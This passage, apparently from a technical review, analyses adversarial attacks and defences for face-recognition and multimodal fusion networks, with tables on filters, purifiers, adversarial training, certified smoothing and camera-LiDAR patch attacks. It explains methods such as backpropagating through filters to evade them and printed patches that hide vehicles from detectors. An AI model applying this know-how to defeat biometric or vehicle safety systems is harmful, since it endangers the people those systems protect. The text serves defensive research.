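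| Filter | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00% | 44.25% | 34.00% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 99.50% | 66.50% | 59.25% |
| Gaussian blur, radius 1 | 99.00% | 64.50% | 55.50% |
| Median, 3 × 3 pixels | 99.75% | 59.25% | 50.75% |
| Bit depth, 4 bits | 99.00% | 58.25% | 51.75% |

Mahmoudifar concludes that JPEG compression at quality 50 is the best trade-off, and the figures from this test support that. Median filtering kept clean accuracy higher, but only by one pair out of 400. JPEG compression recovered about two fifths of the accuracy lost to each attack, but the system was still wrong on 41% of pairs under PGD.

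Mahmoudifar states that the test was non-adaptive, and the choice of network may also have made the filters look more effective than they are. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) tested a much heavier Gaussian blur on three face networks under PGD with a budget of 4/255. The blur stopped 51.4% of the attacks on FaceNet, but only 2.8% of those on ArcFace and the same share on MobileFaceNet. A filter that works on a FaceNet-type model may therefore do very little for ArcFace.

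### Attacking through the filter

An attacker who knows that a filter *h* stands in front of the network *f* can treat the two as one longer network and attack that. The chain rule gives the gradient of the distance *D* with respect to the original picture:

$$\nabla_x D=J_h^{\top}\,\nabla_z D,\qquad z=h(x)$$

Here *z* is the filtered image, and *J<sub>h</sub>* is the matrix of derivatives of each filtered colour value with respect to each original one. A Gaussian blur is a fixed weighted average, so its derivatives are the weights. An attacker can therefore backpropagate through it exactly, which tends to produce a smoother perturbation that the blur leaves mostly intact.

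Rounding is more awkward for the attacker. Reducing a picture to 4 bits leaves 16 levels, which are 17 steps apart if evenly spaced from 0 to 255. Values of 105 and 106 both become 102, so the gradient there is zero. Most small changes disappear in this way, but a few are greatly magnified. A value of 110 becomes 102 while 111 becomes 119, so a change of one step in the original produces a change of 17 in the filtered picture.

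Attackers usually approximate the missing slopes. They run the real filter when computing the distance, but replace *J<sub>h</sub>* with the identity when computing the gradient, as if the filter did nothing. This is roughly right on average because the rounded value follows the original overall. The same method works for JPEG compression, where the only obstacle to gradients is also a rounding step. For random resizing, attackers average the gradient over many random draws.

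Mahmoudifar cites Athalye and colleagues, who found that some defences with good results in non-adaptive tests failed against adaptive attacks. The thesis includes no adaptive test, so it doesn't show how much of JPEG's 25-point gain under PGD would remain against an adaptive attack. The Carlini and Wagner results in RobFR suggest that it could be very little. A designer might still want the filter, since it takes little computation and hinders an attacker who doesn't know about it.

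### Detectors and purifiers

A detector is a second network that decides whether someone has altered the picture. The winning detector in the 2025 challenge missed 0.19% of attacked pictures and wrongly flagged 3.47% of clean ones.

The detector's false-alarm rate is a bigger problem than it looks because real attacks are rare. If one login in a thousand were an attack, then in a million logins the detector would catch 998 of the 1,000 attacks but also flag about 34,700 legitimate logins, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct. If a system with an FNMR of 1% rejected every flagged login, its false rejections would roughly quadruple.

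A purifier tries to remove the perturbation so that the comparison can go ahead. *FaceGuard* combines a purifier with a detector. During training, a generator produces perturbed faces, the detector learns to tell them from real ones, and the purifier learns a correction mask that cancels the perturbation. Because the generator supplies the attacks, training requires no ready-made collection of them. The detector then scores each new picture, and a score above 0.5 counts as an attack. Kilany and Mahfouz explain that purifying only the suspect pictures avoids damaging clean ones, which prevents many false rejections.

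*FaceGuard* reports that, at an FMR of 0.1%, its purifier raised the share of genuine pairs accepted by an ArcFace model under the learned attack AdvFaces from 34.27% to 77.46%. The system still rejected more than a fifth of genuine pairs. In the example pictures, the purifier mostly changed the colour of the eyes and nose, and weakened the perturbation on the forehead. AdvFaces is a year older than FaceGuard, so it could not have been designed to evade the purifier, and it is not a gradient-sign attack.

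*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* presents a general-purpose purifier for photographs that adds noise to the picture, then uses a generative model to try to remove both the noise and the perturbation in a single step. The test used 1,000 faces from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, and ten-step PGD impersonation attacks with a budget of 4/255. Without a defence, every attack on ArcFace succeeded. With the purifier, 86.8% of attacks failed on ArcFace, 97.8% on FaceNet and 84.9% on MobileFaceNet. Part of the purifier was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, yet it still raised the ArcFace figure by 3.4 points.

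This measure counts a defence as successful if the purified face's similarity to the victim's template is below the match threshold. It does not measure whether the face still matches its owner, so a purifier that replaced every face with a blank square would score 100%. The PGD attack targeted the recognition networks, so the figures are best read as results against an attacker who ignores the purifier.

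How well a purifier works can also depend on the kind of attack. In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested DiffPure, an older purifier that works in a similar way, on two attacks that alter a face's apparent age, pose or expression. DiffPure raised accuracy under one attack, DiffPrivate, by up to 36.6 percentage points and lowered it under the other by up to 6. In *AdvBiom*, Deb and colleagues describe attacks that perturb every pixel as vulnerable to denoising, and claim a significantly higher success rate for their own learned attack under current defences. FGSM and PGD may therefore be among the easier attacks to purify.

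An adaptive attacker can include a detector in his attack just as he can a filter. He adds the detector's score to the quantity he is optimising and looks for a picture that moves the face distance past the threshold while keeping the score below 0.5. Meeting both conditions within the same budget is harder, but 37,632 adjustable colour values give him many ways to do it.

### Adversarial training

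Adversarial training puts attacked pictures, with their correct labels, into the training data. For a face network, Yang and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_{\omega,W}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\lVert\eta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(f_\omega(x_i+\eta_i),\,y_i,\,W\big)$$

Here *f<sub>ω</sub>* is the embedding network, with weights *ω*, and *W* holds the centres of the training identities. For each picture *x<sub>i</sub>* of person *y<sub>i</sub>*, training searches for the perturbation *η<sub>i</sub>* that raises the loss most without changing any colour value by more than *ε* (the inner maximum). It then adjusts the weights to reduce that worst loss (the outer minimum), and repeats the two steps. Afterwards the designer discards *W*, as in ordinary face training, and keeps the embedding network.

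The inner problem is too hard to solve exactly, so Yang and colleagues approximated it with nine steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. Each training step then takes roughly ten times as much computation. They also tried TRADES, which trains on the clean picture and adds a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions. Four more models combined PGD training with margin losses. The table uses the same measures as the one for filters.

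| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | BIM | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, softmax | 91.3% | 12.94 / 12.38 | 10.34 / 10.23 | 2.06 / 2.14 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 12.69 / 12.12 | 10.59 / 10.30 | 2.38 / 2.51 |
| PGD, SphereFace | 88.9% | 12.88 / 19.56 | 9.88 / 12.69 | 1.43 / 1.93 |
| PGD, AM-softmax | 85.0% | 11.62 / 12.50 | 9.88 / 10.64 | 2.00 / 2.41 |
| PGD, CosFace | 86.2% | 11.50 / 11.56 | 9.83 / 10.02 | 1.96 / 2.16 |
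| PGD, ArcFace | 87.7% | 11.62 / 13.81 | 9.89 / 11.42 | 1.86 / 2.35 |

BIM needed a perturbation budget of about 10 to dodge these models, almost six times what it needed on the best undefended model. These figures are also more reliable than those for filters, because the defence is in the weights. A white-box attacker computes gradients from those weights, so the attack already accounts for the defence. A longer attack with several random starts might lower the budgets somewhat.

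The defended models are much less accurate. On the 6,000 test pairs in LFW, an undefended model with 99.6% accuracy makes 24 mistakes, while a defended model with 91.3% accuracy makes 522. Some of the loss may come from the data, because Yang and colleagues trained the defended models on CASIA-WebFace and most of the undefended ones on MS-Celeb-1M. But few operators would accept an error rate of almost 9% on LFW, whatever the cause.

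Networks trained with any of the four margin losses had lower clean accuracy than those trained with plain softmax, and BIM dodging attacks succeeded against them with slightly smaller perturbation budgets. Impersonation became harder with the SphereFace and ArcFace losses. However, a stricter effective threshold would also make dodging easier and impersonation harder, so these results may not reflect a more robust network.

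The protection is also strongest against the kind of change used in training. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack, which limits the overall size of the change, PGD training raised the median for dodging from at most 0.85 without a defence to 2.06, a factor of about two and a half, compared with a factor of six under BIM.

### Training on FGSM alone

Adversarial training with PGD is slow. Using FGSM for the inner attack is faster, but the network can learn to resist FGSM without becoming robust. Mądry and colleagues saw this with small colour photographs, where a network trained only on FGSM examples did extremely well against FGSM but failed completely against PGD. When robustness collapses suddenly in this way during training, it is called catastrophic overfitting.

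An example with a single colour value shows how FGSM training can leave a network vulnerable to PGD. Suppose the budget is 8, and the loss rises until the value has increased by 4, then falls back to its starting level at +8. The slope at the original value is positive, so FGSM jumps to +8, where the loss is low. The outer minimisation uses only the loss at that point, so it does not act to flatten the peak at +4. PGD with steps of 2 climbs to the peak and stays near it. FGSM training favours this kind of curved loss because it is often easier to achieve than a low loss everywhere within the budget.

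A random start makes the trick harder. If the attack starts at a random point between −8 and +8 and then takes one step of 10, it lands on +2 from −8, +4 from −6, and +8 from −2. Over many rounds of training, the attack samples the peak and the points on either side of it, so the network has to lower the loss there too. A one-step attack can still miss narrow peaks, so the designer should keep checking the network with PGD during training.

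Shapira and colleagues applied this approach to faces. They cite Wong and colleagues (2020), who used FGSM in training to make models robust against much stronger attacks, and they describe random starts as critical when training includes attacks. Their own pixel attack takes only two steps of PGD.

### StyleAT and changes of age or pose

StyleAT, a defence that Shapira and colleagues introduced in September 2026, mainly targets semantic attacks, which change something a person would recognise, such as apparent age, lighting or the angle of the head. Their version of this attack, BoundStyle, uses StyleGAN3, a network that generates realistic faces from a list of numbers called a latent code. BoundStyle first finds a code that reproduces the attacker's photograph, then adjusts it over 30 gradient steps to lower the cosine between the generated face and the enrolled one. A limit *β* on the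 overall length of the adjustment keeps the face from changing too much.

StyleAT fine-tunes an existing face network with three triplet losses. Each compares an anchor picture *a* with another picture *p* of the same person and with *n*, the most similar picture of anyone else in the batch:

$$L=\max\big(0,\ \cos(n,a)-\cos(p,a)+\mu\big)$$

The cosines are between the pictures' embeddings, and *μ* is a margin. With *μ* = 0.1, a cosine of 0.6 with the same person and 0.3 with the stranger would give a loss of zero. If an attack on the anchor changed these to 0.35 and 0.40, the loss would be 0.15, and training would pull the same-person pair together and push the anchor and stranger apart. Unlike the objective in RobFR, this loss works directly on the comparisons between embeddings that the attacker targets.

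The first of the three losses uses a clean anchor and preserves ordinary accuracy. The second uses an anchor altered by three quick steps of BoundStyle. The third takes that altered face and adds a pixel perturbation, computed with PGD from a random start at a budget of 24/255. The losses were weighted 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 for a ResNet, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for RepVGG, another convolutional network. Training each network took about four days on eight GPUs, plus a one-time preparation of about nine GPU-days.

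The table gives the share of genuine LFW pairs accepted under white-box BoundStyle attacks, with thresholds set for an FMR of 1%.

| Network | No attack | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, undefended | 99.1% | 93.5% | 70.8% | 39.5% |
| ResNet, StyleAT | 99.5% | 97.7% | 84.3% | 50.7% |
| RepVGG, undefended | 99.1% | 92.6% | 69.4% | 40.5% |
| RepVGG, StyleAT | 99.5% | 97.2% | 84.7% | 54.3% |

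StyleAT helped at every strength without reducing clean accuracy, at least on these 216 pairs. On 156 pairs from a second dataset, VGG-Face, the gains were smaller and the confidence intervals overlapped. Shapira and colleagues claim in their introduction that robust accuracy against BoundStyle rose by up to 28.6%. The largest gain in their white-box results is 15.3 percentage points, for RepVGG at *β* = 2. They report gains of up to 33.3% when the attacker did not know about the defence. The 28.6% figure matches neither result, and the white-box gain is safer to rely on.

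The strongest attacks also alter faces so much that people often no longer see the same person. In one study, 181 participants recognised about 85% of unaltered genuine pairs as the same person. For altered pairs, this fell to 64.8% at *β* = 1, 48.2% at *β* = 2 and 33.2% at *β* = 3. At the setting with the largest gain, the defended RepVGG accepted far more of the altered faces than people did.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the finished models against a plain pixel attack such as FGSM or PGD. The nearest evidence is their comparison of the ResNet trained with and without the pixel loss. Against BoundStyle, including the loss changed accuracy by about one point in either direction. Against DiffPrivate, it raised accuracy by up to 9.3 points, to 47.2% at the strongest setting. DiffPrivate edits the face visibly but seems to add faint pixel noise as well, since JPEG compression and similar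 filters weaken it considerably. The pixel loss therefore probably gives some protection against small perturbations, but its effect on an ordinary gradient-sign attack is unknown.

In this comparison, robustness to pixel noise did not extend to changes of age or pose. Another defence, which trains on faces with adversarial patches, improved accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 16.7 points but worsened most results against BoundStyle.

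### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

All the defences so far rest on tests, and a better attack could overturn any of the results. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. Randomised smoothing, the best-known method for large networks, adds random noise to the picture many times and averages the outputs. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) extends it from class labels to embeddings. The smoothed embedding is

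$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+u)\big],\qquad u\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)$$

where *u* is Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ*. If the attacker moves the picture slightly, the cloud of noisy pictures around it moves too, but the old and new clouds still overlap almost completely. The two averages can't differ by much, however jagged the original network is. For embeddings of length one, the bound is

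$$\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert_2\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}$$

A system can use this directly for verification. The earlier genuine pair has a squared distance of 0.60, and the squared threshold is 1.432. If we assume for simplicity that smoothing changes neither, the unsquared values are 0.775 and 1.197, so a dodging attacker has to move the embedding by at least 0.42. With *σ* = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, the proof guarantees that no perturbation with an overall length below about 0.13 can do this.

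That is a weak guarantee against a gradient-sign attack, which changes every pixel. Changing all 37,632 colour values by *ε* produces a perturbation of length 194*ε*, so the certificate covers a budget of only 0.17 brightness steps. BIM typically needed 1.53 steps to dodge the undefended ArcFace model in RobFR. More noise would extend the guarantee, but *σ* = 0.25 already typically changes each colour value by 64 brightness steps, and a network that sees only very noisy faces will distinguish people less well. Each login would also require many passes through the network to estimate the average.

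*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* tested smoothed classifiers on few-shot classification, in which a network recognises new classes from a few examples. A face system does something similar when it enrols a new person, but it must also reject strangers at a fixed threshold, so the classifiers' accuracy does not give an FMR or FNMR for faces.

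## One attacked input in a multimodal network, 2019 to 2024

When a system combines modalities by a fixed rule, such as averaging two scores, a designer can calculate what an attacker gains by controlling one of them. This is harder when a neural network learns from data how to combine its inputs. From 2019 onwards, several groups tested whether such networks still work when one input is attacked and the others stay clean. None of the networks were biometric. They labelled street scenes, recognised kitchen activities, classified the mood of film reviews, and detected cars and pedestrians, so the percentages from these experiments don't carry over to a gate that checks face and iris. The reason the networks fail is more general and can be shown with a single linear layer.

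### The margin of a linear fusion layer

Suppose each input *x<sub>m</sub>* has its own encoder *φ<sub>m</sub>*, which turns it into a list of features, and a linear layer combines all the features into scores for the possible answers. The decision margin *M* is the score of the right answer minus the score of its closest rival. The network is right as long as *M* is positive. For a linear layer,

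$$M=b+\sum_{m}w_m\cdot\phi_m(x_m)$$

where *w<sub>m</sub>* holds the weights on the features of input *m*, and *b* is a constant. If an attacker changes only input 1, all the other terms stay the same. The clean inputs add a fixed amount to the margin, and the attacker needs to make his own term negative enough to outweigh it. A sign step with budget *ε* gives

$$M_{\text{attacked}}\approx M-\varepsilon\,\lVert g_1\rVert_1$$

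where *g<sub>1</sub>* is the gradient of the margin with respect to the values in input 1.

If the margin is 4, the budget is 8/255 and the gradient norm is 200, the attack lowers the margin by 200 × 8/255 ≈ 6.3, to about −2.3. In a picture with 37,632 colour values, like the aligned face crop, a norm of 200 is an average slope of only about 0.005 per value. The reduction is the same whether the clean inputs supplied 1 or 3 of the original 4 points.

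The smallest budget that defeats this network is 4/200 = 0.02, or 5.1/255. If another clean input added 3 to the margin without changing the gradient, the margin would be 7, and the attack at 8/255 would fail, leaving a margin of 0.7. Fusion can therefore protect a network, but only if the clean inputs add more than the attack takes away, and ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Averaging cosines limits how much a forged face can contribute, because no cosine exceeds 1, but a learned layer has no such limit unless the designer builds one in.

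If input 2 has a gradient norm of 100, attacking it alone subtracts 3.1 from the margin and leaves 0.9, so the answer is still correct. Attacking both inputs subtracts 9.4, because a per-value limit gives each input its own budget and the effects add. The budget needed to defeat the network falls from 5.1/255 for input 1 alone to 3.4/255 for both.

Most fusion networks have more layers after the one that joins the features, and in those later layers the clean inputs' contribution is no longer fixed. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a layer that joins two camera features with three from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. If an attack shifts one camera feature by Δ, each output of the layer shifts by Δ times its weight on that feature. The next layer then receives no purely LiDAR features unless some of those weights are zero.

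A nonlinear layer can even cancel a clean input's contribution. A common type of unit adds its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If the camera contributes 1 and the LiDAR 2, the output is 3. If an attacker lowers the camera's contribution to −2, the output is 0, and the LiDAR's contribution is lost too.

### How training makes one input the weak point

Accuracy on clean data is a poor measure of how much a network relies on each input. Kim and Ghosh (2019) showed this in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* with two sources that share some information, as a camera and a LiDAR scanner both show where an object is.

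For example, suppose the right answer is the sum of a quantity that only source 1 shows, a quantity that only source 2 shows, and ten times a quantity that both show. A linear model can take the shared quantity from either source or both, as long as the two weights add up to 10. Any such split predicts clean data perfectly. The table shows the largest error an attacker can cause by changing each value they control by up to 0.1.

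| Weights on the shared quantity | Source 1 attacked | Source 2 attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 from source 1, 9 from source 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 from each source | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Splitting the shared quantity evenly between the two sources reduces the worst error from a single source but doesn't help against an attacker who controls both. Kim and Ghosh note that the standard least-squares solution splits it evenly. An even split is not always best. If one source also supplies much more important information of its own, the model should take the shared quantity from the other source.

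Their remedy is to alternate training steps on clean data with steps that corrupt each source in turn and update the network on whichever case gives the largest loss. They report that this made a detector of cars and pedestrians robust to noise in either its camera or its LiDAR data without harming performance on clean data. However, their main analysis covers random noise, which does far less harm than a gradient-sign attack.

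Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, prove a related result for attacks with a limit on overall length. For a linear layer on two encoders, no attack on input 1 alone can succeed if its length is below the first of these bounds, and no attack on both can succeed if their combined length is below the second:

$$\frac{M}{c_1\tau_1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{M}{\sqrt{(c_1\tau_1)^2+(c_2\tau_2)^2}}$$

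Here *c* measures how strongly the fusion layer weights an input when it compares the two closest answers, and *τ* is the most that the encoder's evidence for the right answer can change per unit change in the input. Their product is the input's vulnerability. The margin *M* is the same whichever input the attacker chooses, so the input with the higher vulnerability is the better target.

With a margin of 4 and vulnerabilities of 8 and 2, the guaranteed safe length is 0.5 if only input 1 is attacked, 2 if only input 2 is attacked, and 0.485 if both are. Attacking input 2 as well as input 1 hardly helps here because the limit applies to the combined change. Under a per-pixel limit, changing one input doesn't reduce how much the other can change, so attacking the second input adds its full effect.

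According to Yang, Wei and colleagues, training tends to produce such imbalances. If one modality is easy to learn from, the network soon gets most answers right by relying on it, and training then barely improves the encoders for the others. The preferred modality gets a large weight *c* whether or not its encoder is stable. On Kinetics Sounds, a dataset of video clips with sound, PGD was more effective on the audio than on the pictures, both with ordinary training and with three methods meant to make networks more robust. The researchers' own training method strengthens the less reliable modality and then adjusts the weights to raise the guaranteed bound.

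### FGSM on colour and thermal pictures

In *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested one-input FGSM attacks on MFNet. This network takes a colour and a thermal picture of the same street scene and labels every pixel as one of nine classes, including unlabelled background. The dataset has 1,569 such pairs of pictures, about half of them taken at night.

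The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, divided by their combined area and averaged over the nine classes. The table gives the share of the clean score that remained after each attack, with *ε* on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Input attacked | FGSM, ε = 10 | FGSM, ε = 20 | FGSM, ε = 40 | PGD, ε = 10 | PGD, ε = 20 | PGD, ε = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 41.9% | 38.1% | 35.0% | 52.8% | 36.9% | 28.6% |
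| Thermal | 54.6% | 38.9% | 34.2% | 55.2% | 40.6% | 33.2% |
| Both | 33.7% | 30.0% | 28.1% | 35.0% | 27.6% | 27.3% |

Even the smallest FGSM attack on the colour picture cut the network's score by more than half, although the thermal picture was untouched. Attacking both inputs always lowered the score more than attacking either one alone, as the linear formula predicts.

The percentages overstate the network's robustness. Under the strongest attack on both inputs, its accuracy averaged over the classes was 0.111, or one in nine. A network that labelled every pixel as background would get the same accuracy, because it would be right about all of one class and none of the other eight. The 27.3% of the score that remained is therefore probably close to what a useless network would get. If that level is counted as zero, FGSM at *ε* = 10 left about 20% of the useful score when it attacked the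 colour input, 38% when it attacked the thermal input and 9% when it attacked both.

The PGD results at *ε* = 10 look faulty. PGD did less damage than FGSM in all three rows, most clearly on colour, where PGD left 52.8% of the score and FGSM left 41.9%. These results fail Carlini and colleagues' check that iterative attacks do better than single-step ones. Yu and colleagues do not give the number or size of PGD's steps, and too few small steps could explain the result. A properly tuned attack would probably have left less of the score than any figure reported at this budget.

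They also conclude that the fused network was as vulnerable as one with a single input. Their tables include only the fused network, so the experiment shows that fusion did not prevent the damage, but not whether fusion reduced it.

### Three tasks, each with three inputs

When one input is attacked, a network with three inputs still has a majority of clean ones, unlike a network with two, so one might expect the clean inputs to outweigh the attack. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested this on three tasks in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, which they describe as, to their knowledge, the first experimental study of its kind.

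The first task used EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of 39,596 clips filmed from the cook's viewpoint. The network had to name the action with one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns, using the pictures, the motion between frames, and the sound. The second used KITTI, a driving dataset, and the network had to draw boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists, using a colour picture, a depth map from LiDAR and one estimated from two cameras. The third used CMU-MOSI, and the network had to judge whether a speaker in a film review was positive or negative, using video, sound and text.

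The attacks used ten steps of PGD on one input at a time. The perturbation limits were 8/256 for the pictures and motion in EPIC-Kitchens, 16/256 for all three inputs in KITTI, and 8/256 for the video in CMU-MOSI. The limit for sound was 0.8 in the units of the processed audio. The text attack instead replaced one word per sentence. The table gives results for concatenation networks, which join the features of all three inputs and feed them to further layers.

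| Task | No attack | Picture or video attacked | Other inputs attacked one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the action | 30.2% | 0.0% | Motion 0.0%, sound 0.0% |
| Detecting cars (average precision) | 93.5% | 14.3% | LiDAR depth 1.6%, camera depth 3.6% |
| Positive or negative review | 79.8% | 51.2% | Sound 56.9%, text 39.5% |

The kitchen network got almost no actions right, whichever input the attacker chose. Networks trained on only two of the inputs got between 21.9% and 25.6% right, so removing the attacked input would have been far better than keeping it. On the film reviews, changing one word per sentence lowered the network's accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing.

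Yang, Lin and colleagues trained a separate network for each input and averaged the networks' raw scores, much like score-level fusion, but this did no better. Accuracy on the kitchen clips fell from 27.6% to 0.0% whichever input was attacked. Raw scores have no upper limit, so one very high score for a wrong answer can outweigh two moderate scores for the right one. A majority vote would at least limit each input to one vote.

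The attacker does not need to know how the network combines its inputs. In another test, the researchers trained a classifier for one input on top of the fused network's encoder, attacked that classifier, and gave the fused network the altered input and two clean ones. Accuracy was still only 0.1% to 0.4%. This is not a full black-box attack, because the attacker needs the encoder, but many systems are built on public encoders, which an attacker could get without seeing the fusion layers.

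### Finding and excluding the odd one out

Yang, Lin and colleagues repaired these networks by adding a detector that looks for an input inconsistent with the others. With three inputs, the detector outputs four probabilities that add up to one, one for each input being the attacked one and one for all of them being clean. Four small fusion networks then combine the features. Three of them leave out one input each, and the fourth uses all three. The final features are the weighted average

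$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{4}o_i\,e_i$$

where *e<sub>i</sub>* is the output of fusion network *i*, and *o<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the detector gives to the matching case.

If the detector assigns a probability of 0.90 to an attack on the picture, 90% of the final features come from the network that uses only motion and sound, and 10% come from networks that still use the picture. If those networks were as sensitive as the one in the earlier example, and the attacker could not change the detector's output, the attack would reduce the margin by about 0.6 instead of 6.3. In practice, the attacker can attack the detector too, because its output depends on the altered picture.

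To prepare the network for an attack on one input, training runs PGD on each input in turn against the whole network, including the detector. The detector learns to identify the altered input, and the fusion networks learn to give the right answer despite it. Training leaves the encoders unchanged, which reduces computation and protects accuracy on clean data. For KITTI, training adjusted only about 3.3% of the network's parameters. The saving was much smaller for the kitchen clips, because the fusion networks had more parameters than the encoders.

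The next table shows accuracy in naming kitchen actions. The attacks were adaptive, with full knowledge of each defence. The ensembling layer comes from Kim and Ghosh. The gating layer comes from other earlier work and multiplies each input's features by a learned weight that depends on the inputs. Both were trained on attacked examples. The last row, which the researchers call the oracle, uses networks trained without the attacked input, as if a perfect detector had removed it.

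| Fusion method | No attack | Pictures attacked | Motion attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, no defence | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ensembling layer | 30.5% | 6.6% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Gating layer | 30.6% | 6.2% | 14.3% | 7.0% |
| Odd-one-out detector | 31.4% | 16.8% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Oracle | – | 21.9% | 23.8% | 25.6% |

The detector restored accuracy to between 16.8% and 22.1%, well above the other defences and up to 93% of the oracle's accuracy. A control with random detector outputs still scored 0.0% under every attack, so the extra training alone was not enough.

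Results on KITTI were even better, with average precision for cars between 85.1% and 89.8% under attack, compared with 41.6% to 57.2% for the gating layer. Clean precision was slightly lower than the undefended network's, at 90.6% compared with 93.5%. On the film reviews, the detector outperformed gating by only about four to seven percentage points. With sound attacked, random detector outputs did slightly better than the trained detector (74.5% against 73.2%), so the extra training probably accounts for much of the improvement there.

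The ranking of the defences depended on the attack. When the attacker computed the perturbation on a single-input classifier without considering the defence, the gating layer classified 22.7% to 26.3% of the kitchen actions correctly, and the odd-one-out detector 24.5% to 27.1%. Testing only this non-adaptive attack would have made the two defences look almost equally good. Both did better here than the oracle, which is therefore a benchmark rather than an upper limit. They could do so because an altered input that no longer fools the network still contains useful information.

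Ten steps of PGD is a fairly short attack on a network with a detector, and more steps or several random starts might find changes that this test missed. The researchers also attacked the encoders' features directly, and the defended network still got 20.8% to 23.5% of the actions right, which is some further reason to trust the repair.

They used only the film reviews to compare it with ordinary adversarial training of the whole network. The network trained this way was 0.4 to 3.8 percentage points more accurate under attack, but much less accurate on clean reviews (61.2% against 82.0%). Oddly, it was more accurate on attacked reviews (69.9% to 74.4%) than on clean ones. Something may have gone wrong in training it, so the comparison is weak evidence against adversarial training.

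### When an inconsistent input gives itself away

The repair requires at least three inputs, because a disagreement between two does not by itself show which is wrong. Majority voting has the same limit.

It also assumes that the attacker changes only one input. The detector's training never includes two altered inputs at once. An attacker who controls two of the three inputs could try to make both indicate the same wrong answer, so that the clean input would be the odd one out. Yang, Lin and colleagues leave physical attacks and attacks on several inputs to future work.

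Finally, the inputs have to share enough information for the detector to find a conflict between them. In KITTI, all three inputs show the same objects, and any one alone gives an average precision of at least 87% for cars. The detector identified the attacked input in 93.5% to 98.2% of cases. The inputs in kitchen clips have less in common. For example, the sound of chopping doesn't reveal what the cook is chopping. The detector was right in 73.4% to 88.6% of attacks on these clips. It also flagged a third of clean clips as attacked, though this didn't reduce the network's accuracy on them.

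Accuracy under attack also depends on where the network combines its inputs. In a test on UCF-101, another action dataset, the inputs were two to five frames from a video, and the attacker altered one of them. A network that joined the frames before processing them classified 16.3% to 22.5% of actions correctly. A network that processed each frame separately and averaged the results classified 46.9% correctly with two frames and 67.0% with five, compared with 73.5% on five clean frames.

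With early fusion, the altered frame affects features from the clean frames at every layer. Late fusion prevents this until the end, and averaging over more frames dilutes the altered frame's effect. But averaging three modalities failed completely on the kitchen clips, so late fusion does not guarantee robustness. Frames of one video are nearly identical, and a network can usually identify the action from any one of them, while a network given only the kitchen sounds identified 12.1% of the actions correctly.

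### Attacking a detector through its less important sensor

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the input that contributes least to accuracy is also the least useful to an attacker, as a designer might expect. They used six networks that detect objects around a car from cameras and LiDAR. LiDAR contributes far more to accuracy than the cameras do. One of the networks, DeepInteraction, has an average precision of 0.692 with LiDAR alone and 0.699 with both sensors, so the cameras add almost nothing.

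The researchers attacked only the camera pictures. They used printed patches instead of faint changes to every pixel, so this was not a gradient-sign attack, though it also used gradients. For each network, they computed a map of where changes to the picture did the most harm. They then optimised a patch either for the road, to hide everything nearby, or for the back of a vehicle, to hide that vehicle.

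A road patch of 2 × 2.5 metres reduced average precision from 0.824 to 0.353 on BEVFusion-PKU and from 0.886 to 0.553 on BEVFusion-MIT. On the other four fused networks, it changed precision by less than 2%. The vehicle patch, which was one metre square, was more reliable. It lowered the patched vehicle's detection score on all six networks, from 0.728 to 0.156 on average, which is below the minimum of 0.3 for a detection. On DeepInteraction, the score fell from 0.658 to 0.110, even though that network barely depends on its cameras.

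These results fit the margin formula. A sensor's contribution to accuracy depends on how much correct evidence it adds to the margin, while its use to an attacker depends on the size of the gradient. The score fell by 69% to 89% on the fused networks and by 90% on a camera-only network, so the LiDAR data helped a little.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference between road and vehicle patches to the image encoder, not the fusion method. The two networks that the road patch fooled use a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image. When they retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet, which works mostly on small neighbourhoods, the sensitive areas shrank towards the objects. The choice of encoder for one input can therefore determine which attacks on the fused network are possible.

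The tests covered few situations. For each type of patch, the researchers designed the patch on one half of a single driving scene and tested it on the other half. A larger road patch still cut BEVFusion-PKU's precision by 59% from nine metres away but had almost no effect from ten. The researchers also printed a patch and photographed it on a closed road with three pedestrians, whose average detection score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The LiDAR data in that test came from an existing recording with people in similar positions, so it did not test a complete car.

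### Unequal reliance in later networks

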